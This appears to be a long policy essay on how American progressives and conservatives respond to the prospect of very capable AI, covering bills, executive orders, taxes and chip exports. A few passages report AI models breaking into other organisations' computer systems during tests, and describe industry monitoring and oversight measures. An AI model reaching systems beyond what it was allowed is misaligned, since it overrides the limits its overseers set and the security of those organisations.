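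Real rates have risen since the essay appeared. The yield on ten-year American inflation-protected bonds was around 1.4% in January 2023 and reached about 2.5% that October. Between late February and 20 October 2026, real ten-year yields rose in every G7 country, by about three-quarters of a percentage point in Britain. The OBR links the latest rise partly to higher energy prices and expectations about central banks, and notes that some commentators blame government deficits and competition for money from AI investment. That competition is an effect of AI, but building data centres can raise rates even if nobody expects superintelligence.

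In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate AI's influence on American bond yields by examining how yields moved around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument implies that yields should have risen if each new model made investors expect faster growth. However, the study covered few releases, and other news was also moving bond prices.

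The link between growth and interest rates also complicates the administration's case for cheaper borrowing. AI may hold down inflation by lowering costs, which would let the Federal Reserve cut short-term rates for a while. But if investors came to expect the growth that AI companies predict, long-term real rates should rise. A finance minister who believed those predictions would have good reason to sell thirty-year bonds now, while investors still accept a low rate.

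## The American left

The American left here means the progressive wing of the Democratic Party, the independent senator Bernie Sanders, and the academics, magazines and campaign groups close to them. Since 2021 the left has given two accounts of AI. In one, AI is an overpriced failure that companies are forcing on the public. In the other, AI will take most people's jobs or escape human control. The AI companies are to blame in both accounts, so a movement opposed to corporate power can easily accept both.

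The two accounts contradict each other about what AI can do, but not necessarily about whether investors will make money from it. Many investors in nineteenth-century railways lost their savings on lines that carried trains for generations, so a senator can expect AI shares to crash and still fear superintelligence. But if AI will never do office work properly, it won't permanently replace most office workers.

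### Stochastic parrots and *The AI Con*

The argument that AI is less capable than it seems began in linguistics. In 2021 Emily Bender of the University of Washington, with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, published a paper on the dangers of large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. They objected to the energy the models used and the prejudices they absorbed from internet text. They also called the models "stochastic parrots" (stochastic means governed by chance) and worried that people would mistake the models' fluent writing for thought.

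The name depends on a distinction between form and meaning. Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, so it encounters only form, the words and their order. Bender takes meaning to connect words to things outside language, such as a coconut or a speaker's intention. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes her conclusion that training on form alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

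In 2020 Bender and a colleague illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, and an octopus taps the cable. It learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually it answers one of the islanders in the other's place without her noticing. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't give a useful answer.

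Today's chatbots could give reasonable advice on fending off a bear with sticks, because people have written a great deal about both. This doesn't refute Bender's argument, which is about what understanding is, a question no test score could settle. But because her argument is about understanding, it can't show what AI will be able to do. An accountancy firm, for example, needs correct accounts, whether or not its software understands money. Critics also doubt that prediction is shallow, since a model may need some internal representation of the world to predict text about it well. Besides training models to predict text, developers now reward them for good answers and train them to solve problems step by step.

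Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna added an economic claim in *The AI Con* (2025). They called AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets", and predicted that it would make people's jobs much worse without replacing them. The writer Cory Doctorow described a scenario in which people do lose their jobs, because managers believe the sales pitch and replace good staff with software that can't do the work. So someone who thinks AI is a failure can still expect mass layoffs. On this view, the remedy would be to give workers more power over what their employers buy, and there would be no need to plan for an economy without jobs.

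### AGI as a sales pitch

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, raised similar doubts about AGI in 2025. It argued that companies use AGI as "the argument to end all other arguments". A company that says AGI is near can ask investors for more money and governments to overlook the harm it does now. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had dismissed AI's effect on the climate, saying that people wouldn't cooperate to solve climate change anyway. By this reasoning, governments should build more data centres and hope that AGI finds a solution.

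The institute also complained that nobody could check such promises, because companies define AGI as they please. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that could generate $100 billion in profits. In a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The institute argued that even warnings of human extinction help the industry, because they make flawed products look all-powerful and encourage a race with China.

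This is a good reason to discount what companies say about AGI, but a forecast can be both profitable and correct. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute have no AI products to sell, and METR's assessment of Anthropic came out the year after the AI Now Institute's critique. The survey was about scaling up the methods of early 2025, so its results don't cover what newer methods might do. Later events have also weakened the claim about extinction warnings. In September 2026 progressives in Congress relied on such warnings when they proposed to outlaw superintelligence, which several of the companies are trying to build.

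### The charge of abdication

In 2025 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on X that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. Kagan-Kans made a similar criticism in Transformer in February 2026, writing that the left had decided to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once.

Kagan-Kans drew his main evidence from magazines. The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1 had all described chatbots as machines that predict or rearrange text without thinking. In autumn 2025, N+1 predicted that the AI bubble would burst and that progress, which it thought was already slowing, would stall. Within weeks, developers released three much stronger models. Kagan-Kans also cited a survey in which 44% of Republican political consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones.

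Kagan-Kans thinks the left has been slow to plan for very capable AI partly because of where researchers work. Those who expect fast progress tend to join companies, which have the computers they need, so people who listen mainly to universities hear mainly from sceptics. As the left-wing writer Matt Bruenig told him, the technology industry had also spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, which gave people good reason to distrust its claims about AI.

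The quotations show that the parrot argument had spread, but not how many people on the left believed it. Chueri and Törnberg's study of parliaments found that left and right differed only slightly in how often they discussed AI and work. Kagan-Kans exempted politicians, especially Sanders. Alex Bores, a Democrat then running for Congress in New York, told him that politicians took AI more seriously because worried constituents kept raising it.

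Two readers answered in the comments. One called the article "deranged" because it quoted accurate criticism from the left and then accused the critics of refusing to listen. This reader listed unreliable answers, extra work for employees, environmental damage and the unpaid use of people's writing. The other, a historian, said that scholars in the humanities worry mostly about students who use AI before they have learned to do the work themselves. Both replies show that the left had plenty to say about AI, but they object to AI as it exists, while Achiam had complained about silence on what comes next.

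Others on the left deny that anything dramatic is coming. "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in late November 2026, as Common Dreams reported. She thinks the danger is the people who control the technology. If she is right, the left has not abdicated any responsibility by declining to plan for superintelligence.

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, himself a progressive, made the charge more strongly in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*. He compares the left's doubts to climate denial, because critics retreat from one claim to the next as the evidence against them grows. They said that AI couldn't reason, then that no serious business used it, then that the industry was a bubble. Against the claim that nobody needs AI, he points out that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026.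 It is hard to explain that growth as a trick on customers, though it doesn't show that the company's shares are worth their price. The comparison with climate denial goes too far, because climate scientists broadly agree about warming, whereas AI forecasters differ by decades on when very capable AI will arrive.

### Sanders's forecast of lost jobs

Sanders became the best-known politician on the left to assume that AI would work. He is the senior opposition member of the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions (HELP). In October 2025, the committee's minority staff warned in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs, about six in ten, within ten years.

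Sanders's staff produced their estimate of job losses by asking ChatGPT to go through the federal government's job descriptions for the whole economy and predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. The answers implied the loss of 89% of fast-food jobs, 64% of accounting jobs and 47% of heavy-truck driving jobs. The staff conceded that the analysis had "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and represented one possible future.

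Using a language model to rate tasks is defensible, since economists do it too, but inferring job losses from those ratings is much weaker. A machine may be able to do a task but cost more than a person, and an accountant who hands over half of her tasks may take on more clients. Acemoglu allowed for cost and estimated that 4.6% of tasks would be affected over the same length of time. His figure is probably too low if AI keeps improving, but the staff's method can't show whether 100 million is too high. The ranking is also odd, because fast-food workers lose 89% of their jobs and software developers only 54%, although AI has made some of its clearest progress in programming. The fast-food losses depend on cheap and capable robots as well as AI.

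*Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, criticised the report from the right. The report is also awkward for the left, because it relies on ChatGPT's forecast for the labour market, which anyone who thinks ChatGPT only parrots text has no reason to trust.

### Taxes and a public stake

In May 2026 two prominent progressives proposed taxing AI to pay for its effects. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the money for universal healthcare, free education, a jobs guarantee and better unemployment insurance. Greg Casar, the Texan congressman who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted to tax tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that an AI model processes. According to Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*, he argued that revenue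 would rise automatically if AI use and layoffs grew together. The tax would also raise money if employers laid people off before AI companies made any profit, when a tax on profits would raise nothing.

In August, Casar and two colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. Common Dreams' *'As Toxic as AIPAC'* describes it as a tax on the largest AI companies to fund a Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs to offset layoffs. Casar's model was the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Depression.

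Sanders went further in June with his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would require any company with annual AI sales of $200 million to make a one-time transfer of half its stock to a public fund. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that hurt the public. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reports his estimate that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and pay out 5% a year, or more than $1,000 for every American.

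Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, so the payments would use up almost the whole dividend, and spending on schools, housing and health would depend on the companies growing. A thousand dollars a year is a twelfth of what Andrew Yang promised each adult, and would hardly help someone who had lost a salary. To pay every American $12,000 a year, the fund would have to be worth about $80 trillion. That could happen only if AI companies took over much of the economy, and in that case people would need the money. A public stake therefore suits an uncertain future better than a fixed payment.

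Sanders told AP that the public would lose nothing "even if there is a bust in the bubble". The government would pay nothing for the shares, but existing shareholders, including some pension savers, would lose half of their holdings. Any programme that relied on the dividend would also lose its funding in a crash.

### A moratorium and a ban

Sanders was also the first member of Congress to call for a halt to building data centres, according to *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026). He put the idea into a moratorium bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies* quotes him as saying that a halt "will give democracy a chance to catch up". Bregman replies that companies would build in Texas if California stopped them, and in Abu Dhabi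 if Texas did. A national moratorium would prevent companies from moving to another state, but they could still build abroad.

That summer, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained access to other organisations' computer systems during tests. Sanders's office cited these incidents when he and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports. The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. The department could supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve companies that broke it.

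Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise their bill's definition of superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. AI capable of disempowering humanity would also count. The word "match" would bring in AGI, and a strict regulator might decide that some products already on sale match people across a broad enough range. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an AP story in the Los Angeles Times, describes a narrower rule, for AI that exceeds human ability. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but AP considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

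Its prospects improved in November, when Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Late that month Alexander Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that superintelligence was arriving. Sanders responded that the new majority must pass the moratorium, pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona said that a pause and a ban should be Congress's top priority and couldn't wait until 2027. Neither majority is large enough to override a veto from President Trump, who has resisted far milder rules.

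### Preparing for a crash

The same politicians were also preparing for the AI companies to fail. In November 2025 Ocasio-Cortez warned of a "massive economic bubble" that could threaten stability as the 2008 financial crisis had. Common Dreams' *Ocasio-Cortez Says 'We Should Not Be Entertaining a Bailout' of AI Industry* pairs her warning with an article by two leaders of the AI Now Institute, who wrote that nobody yet knew whether AI would transform the economy or even make a profit. On the day Ocasio-Cortez spoke, Warren asked the White House to promise not to rescue OpenAI. FedScoop's *Warren wants Trump White House to promise it won't bail out OpenAI* reports her suspicion that the company was deliberately tying itself to the government so that the government couldn't let it fail.

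On 29 October 2026, five days before the elections, Casar and Maxine Waters, joined by 11 other Democrats, introduced a House resolution calling on the government to refuse insolvent AI companies emergency loans and new capital, and to help workers, retirees and poor communities instead. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports their argument that AI firms hold trillions of dollars in debt, much of it from private lenders whose terms outsiders can't see. The resolution wouldn't have the force of law, but Casar wants a vote early in the new Congress so that every member has to take a position.

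The warning soon looked reasonable. In November, Anthropic's shares lost more than 20% within about a day of going on sale, and the Nasdaq had its worst week since 2020. The idea then spread beyond the progressive wing to Senator Adam Schiff, a more conventional Democrat, who planned a similar resolution in the Senate, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026).

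Casar leads both the resolution against bailouts and the House effort to ban superintelligence. The two positions are compatible because the resolution concerns debts and share prices, and a company that had borrowed too much could still build superintelligence. Some of his allies make the stronger claim that the product itself is bad. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, called the industry a "boondoggle" in Common Dreams' *'Not One Dollar'*. Politicians in opposition could work with both sides without settling that disagreement. A majority that writes budgets will find this harder, because it has to estimate how much a tax on AI would raise.

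### Which policies work either way

The table gives the likely effect of the main proposals in each case.

| Proposal | If AI disappoints and the companies fail | If AI can do most intellectual work |
|---|---|---|
| No bailouts | Investors can't pass their losses to taxpayers | Seldom matters, unless a bankrupt company owns a dangerous model |
| Health insurance that doesn't depend on a job | Protects people in a recession | Protects many more people, for longer |
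| Public jobs agency | Works as it did in the 1930s | Works only while people can do something useful |
| Tax on tokens | Raises little | Raises more as AI replaces workers |
| Half of AI companies' stock | Worth little | Pays a growing dividend |
| Data-centre moratorium | Avoids power stations that nobody will need | Gains time, unless other countries build instead |
| Ban on superintelligence | Forbids something nobody can build | Prevents the main danger, if other countries join |
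| 32-hour week at full pay | Raises hourly labour costs by a quarter | Shares out the remaining work, but gives employers more reason to automate |

Health insurance is the strongest of these proposals, because Congress could pass it without taking any view about AI. The jobs agency is nearly as robust, but Casar's token tax is a poor way to fund it. The tax would work well if AI succeeds, but if the AI companies collapsed and caused a recession, unemployment would rise just as the revenue disappeared, and the government would have to borrow.

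A strict rule against bailouts could also go wrong if AI is dangerous. Suppose a company runs out of money while it owns a model that can break into power grids. The government might want to pay the security staff for a few months, or buy the model to keep it away from other bidders. Congress could let the government secure dangerous models while shareholders and lenders still take their losses.

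The public stake and the ban conflict. If the bill passed with its broader definition, the companies would have to stop much of their most valuable research, and the shares in the public fund would lose value. A government that sent every voter a cheque from AI profits might also hesitate to enforce a pause. Sanders wants the fund's commission to use its votes to slow the companies down, but doing so would reduce the fund's own dividends.

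### How far the left's programme has changed

The expectation of very capable AI has changed what leading progressives propose on taxation and ownership much more than what they propose on working time and welfare. The token tax and the wealth fund come close to the fourth degree of incorporation, because neither would raise much if AI remained a minor industry. The rest of the programme is at the third degree. These bills come from a few members of Congress, and the Democratic Party as a whole has not adopted them.

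The clearest change is in proposals about ownership. In his 2019 presidential campaign, Sanders proposed that large companies give their workers 20% of their stock and let them elect 45% of the board. The Senate HELP Committee minority staff proposed both policies again in 2025 as a response to AI. These policies would do little for people who had already lost their jobs to AI, because only employees would receive shares. The 2026 wealth fund would pay every American, employed or not. Sanders justifies the fund by saying that companies trained AI on humanity's collective knowledge. That would be true even of a mediocre chatbot, but the size of the fund makes sense only if AI succeeds.

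The left now also cites AI as a reason for a shorter working week, which it already supported. Sanders introduced a bill for a 32-hour week in 2024, and his staff still defended the idea mainly by pointing to how much more productive workers have become since the 1940s. Most of the welfare proposals also predate the fear of AI. Warren makes hers conditional on millions of people losing their jobs, which is a sensible way to plan under uncertainty, but progressives campaigned for universal healthcare and a jobs guarantee long before ChatGPT.

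The proposal on pensions is the least suited to the forecast. The report that predicted the loss of nearly 100 million jobs also called for a return to defined benefit pensions, in which an employer guarantees retired workers an income usually based on salary and years of service. An accountant who lost her job to AI at 40 and never found another would stop earning such a pension 25 years before she reached retirement age.

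## The American right

Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress throughout 2025 and 2026, so their disagreements about AI shaped American policy more than the left's did. Prominent figures on the right mostly accept that AI is powerful but disagree about what it threatens, and they fall roughly into three factions.

- The Trump administration and its allies in the technology industry treat AI as a race with China. They assume that the country with the leading AI industry will be richer and stronger, and that regulation could cost America the lead.
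- Populists such as Steve Bannon, a broadcaster and former Trump strategist, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri see AI as a threat to workers, families and human control. They assume that companies will use it against ordinary people unless the government stops them.
- Traditionalist conservatives regard rapid change itself as the danger. They need to assume only that AI will change society faster than people and institutions can adapt.

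The first two factions were arguing before Trump returned to office. In December 2024 Elon Musk defended visas for skilled foreign engineers as essential to American technology, and Bannon attacked them as a way to replace American workers. Trump sided with Musk at the time.

### Dominance and deregulation

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed an order that made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy (Federal Register, 2025). It told officials to find and remove anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with this aim.

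Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach at an AI summit in Paris that February. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. CIO Dive reported that he promised a "pro-worker growth path", and Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* quotes him on AI and jobs: "It will never replace human beings." The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* as a case for "permissionless innovation", which means letting companies try new things without prior approval.

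In May 2025 Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, which set out the opposing view. He thought people overestimated the threat to jobs, and pointed out that cash machines hadn't put bank tellers out of work. He also doubted that America should pause if China might not. Three months later David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had proved wrong, because several companies' models were competing closely and none was pulling away. At least two of the administration's leading figures had therefore considered a fast take-off, and one had publicly rejected it, so ignorance doesn't explain why the administration left superintelligence out of its plans.

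The administration set out its full programme in July 2025 in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In his opening statement, Trump calls AI a transformative technology and demands "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The policies, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), are mostly about building and using AI. They include faster permits for data centres, a larger electricity grid, training for electricians, and exports of American chips and models to allies. None of the recommendations mentions AGI or superintelligence.

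The plan's diagnosis is surprisingly close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. It identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the bottleneck, and gives healthcare as an example. But it acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, and proposes a military research programme on understanding and controlling AI. It also warns that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological and nuclear weapons, and calls for a small federal testing centre to examine them. These passages put the plan at the third degree of incorporation, although its economic policy is an industrial policy.

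### The attempt to override state laws

Congress had passed no general law on AI, so states wrote their own. The administration's allies wanted Congress to preempt those laws, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a tax and spending bill. Hawley and Bannon had campaigned against the ban. Three weeks later, in the Action Plan, the administration promised not to interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws".

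By December Trump had become much less patient. His order of 11 December (Federal Register, 2025) argues that fifty different sets of rules burden start-ups and that companies must be free to innovate if America is to win "a race with adversaries for supremacy". A president can't cancel a state law by order, because preemption generally needs an act of Congress or a regulation based on one, so the order used several kinds of pressure instead.

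1. The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the most burdensome laws. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money, and other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
3. Two federal commissions would consider whether their existing powers override state rules on what models disclose or what answers they give.
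4. White House advisers would draft a law for Congress. It would leave states free to protect children, to decide how their own agencies use AI, and largely to regulate data centres.

The American right has traditionally defended the powers of the states, so preempting state AI laws is one of the few cases where AI led the administration to depart from an older principle. This doesn't show that Trump expected superintelligence. He wrote in the order that "we remain in the earliest days of this technological revolution", and a desire to save companies the cost of following fifty different sets of rules would explain the policy equally well. The White House published its recommendations for a law in March 2026, but passing one would require Democratic votes in the Senate.

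The first substantial concession to safety came on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, has the National Security Agency decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners so that, for example, power grid operators can repair weaknesses early. This is close to Toner's adaptation buffer, though a month is short. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly bars its use to create a licensing system.

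### From "HOAX" to accord

In September 2026 researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought the company was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade". The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* describes what followed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction above 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down, and nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies supported the idea.

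Trump replied on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. In further posts he called AI risk a "HOAX" spread by "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". Fifteen days later he had executives to lunch at the White House and presented a safety agreement, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers of control:

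- the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other computer systems by accident;
- an internal team checks that this monitoring works;
- an outside auditor checks it too;
- an independent committee of the board receives both sets of findings.

Banks use similar layers to prevent fraud. They help when a company sincerely wants to find its own mistakes, but they don't specify what it must do if the auditor finds a model dangerous. The accord sets no limit on the speed of development, which was Amodei's main concern. It is also unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The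 signatories did leave open the possibility that some of the measures would become law.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the Director of National Intelligence would chair the force and that it would consult religious organisations as well as companies. Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, are members. At its first meeting, the group asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control and accountability of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The group's report is due in early February 2027.

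The Force may go further than the accord. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes whether the law should require AI companies to report hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. The report must also cover civil liberties and the harm that excessive regulation might do. Neither outlet lists jobs, taxes or pensions among the group's subjects. On 5 November, two days after the elections, the Justice Department added its own task force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as a unit to protect American AI from foreign states, organised crime and fraud, which are all threats from people rather than from AI acting on its own.

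### What the administration means by "Super Intelligence"

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their documents and on their websites. He had complained to the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes his explanation: "It's not artificial. It's very powerful." According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the order in full, he also wanted to improve the public's increasingly poor opinion of AI.

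The order borrows the definition of AI in an existing law, so it doesn't claim that anyone has built superintelligence in the usual sense. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, which includes a spam filter. Trump gave his science adviser until 28 November to propose a new definition that reflects what the best systems can do. A month into that period he promised on social media to ban the term "AI", and in early November he declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence". He added that states could become rich "by having them", so he apparently meant data centres. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reproduces both posts.

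This makes official documents a poor guide to what the government expects. An agency that wants to warn about AI that far surpasses the best human experts no longer has an ordinary word for it. Voters who hear that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence may reasonably think he wants to ban chatbots.

The Tribune's *Inaugurating the era of Super Intelligence* reports that Trump told the executives AI was "maybe the biggest thing there's ever been". He has also said that it could change more than the industrial revolution did, which would make it transformative AI by the usual definition. But he hasn't given a date, and the administration's budget forecast of 3% growth a year doesn't reflect a change on that scale.

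### The populist alternative

Senator Hawley has come closer than anyone in the administration to writing the possibility of superintelligence into law. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers would have to submit their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if they refused. The department would also have to plan for superintelligence, with nationalisation among its options. This provision suggests that Hawley is not certain AI will remain an ordinary industry.

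Hawley's economic proposals are more cautious. He and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed that large companies report how many people they lay off because of AI. This would give the government better evidence but no plan for the people who lost their jobs. Hawley has also proposed a national minimum wage of $15 an hour. Srnicek and Williams wanted higher wages partly because they would give employers a reason to automate, so this policy could encourage the automation that populists like Hawley fear.

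Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, concentrated on families. *Which party will lead the fight to rein in AI?* (Goldberg, 2025) describes DeSantis's proposal for an "AI Bill of Rights", which would require companies to tell customers when they were dealing with AI, give parents control over their children's chatbots and limit AI in mental health counselling. These measures would be useful with the AI of 2025 and do not require a forecast. Goldberg, a liberal columnist, was surprised to agree with the right-wing commentator Matt Walsh, who thought Americans were "sleepwalking into a dystopia" and asked whether they would let AI take everything from them.

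Populists agree with the administration that China is an enemy, but draw different conclusions. Bannon opposes selling advanced chips to China and also wants limits on the American companies that buy them. In September 2026 he even appeared with Sanders at a rally in Washington. The administration's supporters answer both populists and safety researchers that America has to beat China. According to The American Conservative, they also blame much of the criticism on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long funded work on AI risk. That explanation doesn't fit Bannon or Walsh, who have little in common with the movement apart from concern about AI.

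### Rapid change as the danger

The American Conservative's argument starts from conservatives' wish to keep their institutions, values and familiar way of life. Conservatives usually think these contain more practical knowledge than any planner could write down, because generations have adjusted them by trial and error. That adjustment takes time, and if AI changed work, war and education within ten years, people would have to replace old arrangements before they had learned which ones mattered.

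On this view, even an obedient AI that worked as intended could do harm. If it took over most teaching and office work in five years, communities could lose the habits and duties that held them together. The argument therefore depends less on forecasts of AGI than Coxon's does, although it still requires fast adoption. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread over decades, a conservative could treat it like electricity, which also spread over decades.

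The magazine calls for humility but doesn't propose a speed limit or a law. A traditionalist also has to decide what to do about China, since military defeat would damage American institutions more than any chatbot would. The author expects that by 2028 Republicans will be firmly in favour of as much AI as possible and Democrats firmly sceptical. The author regards the next year and a half as decisive for conservatives who want a different outcome.

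### Testing the race against chip exports

Politicians who call AI a race may believe that one country will soon build AI that gives it a lasting military and economic lead. Or they may expect a long commercial contest, won by the country whose chips and models most of the world uses, which is how Sacks has described victory. Both beliefs support faster permits for data centres, but they have different implications for other policies.

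| Policy | If decisive AI were likely by about 2030 | Policy in 2025 and 2026 | The administration's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | Refuse nearly all advanced chips, or negotiate joint limits | Sales of the H200 to approved buyers, but not of newer chips | Jobs, revenue, and keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology |
| Skilled immigration | Admit the best AI researchers at once | A $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas | Employers use the visas to undercut American workers |
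| Labour | Prepare to support people without work | AI training, retraining, and work requirements for some health insurance | AI will make workers more productive |

Nvidia's H200 is one of its strongest AI chips, though newer ones outperform it. In December 2025 Trump allowed the company to sell it to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip that Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell in China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department set conditions for the sales, including a cap at half the volume sold to American customers. Large deliveries didn't follow immediately, because China's government discouraged its companies from buying.

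Trump said the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers. Sacks and other officials argued that if Chinese developers couldn't buy from Nvidia, they would buy from Huawei, its main Chinese rival, which could spend the revenue on better chips and eventually sell them around the world. If the developers could buy American chips, the officials said, they would keep writing software for those chips, and Huawei would grow more slowly.

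Whether this is a good bargain depends heavily on when very capable AI arrives. China can use the extra computing power as soon as it receives the chips, but Huawei's lost growth might take eight years to matter. Under the simple model used earlier for 30-year policies, with a median of four years, the chance that very capable AI still hasn't arrived after eight years is 25%. With the Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates, it is about 84%. A government that sells H200s for strategic reasons is therefore probably relying on a long contest. The decision is also hard to reconcile with the Action Plan, which five months earlier had called denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of national security.

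The sales are only moderate evidence of what officials believe. Trump wanted a trade agreement with China, and Nvidia had lobbied hard. An official who expected decisive AI by 2030 might still have supported the sales, thinking that smuggling made the controls ineffective or that the ban on newer chips would preserve a large enough lead. Someone who favoured a treaty like Plan A might offer chips in exchange for inspections, but the administration asked for money instead.

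The evidence from immigration is weaker. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled workers from abroad. The fee is small for an AI company that pays a researcher millions of dollars, but it might matter to a university or a start-up. Somebody who expected AI to do most programming by 2030 might approve of the fee, since the country would need a few exceptional researchers now and far fewer ordinary programmers later. The lack of any special effort to recruit those researchers is harder to explain. The Action Plan calls for federal agencies to hire leading AI experts but makes no recommendation about visas.

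Labour policy fits Vance's stated belief that AI won't replace people. The Action Plan promises retraining and a research centre to study AI's effect on jobs, including scenarios with different degrees of impact. That centre could be the start of a plan for very capable AI. Meanwhile, the tax and spending law that Trump signed in July 2025 requires many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month from January 2027. The rule is based on the assumption that people who want work can generally find it. If AI eliminated millions of office jobs, the rule would mostly create paperwork for people who couldn't find work.

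The same law gives every American child born from 2025 to 2028 an investment account with $1,000 in shares. Owning shares would matter much more in an economy with few jobs, if wages shrank and profits grew. But $1,000 that grew by 5% a year after inflation would be worth only about $2,400 when the child turned 18. The law's supporters also presented the accounts as a way to encourage saving, not as a response to AI.

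### Could right-wing ideas suit a world with AGI?

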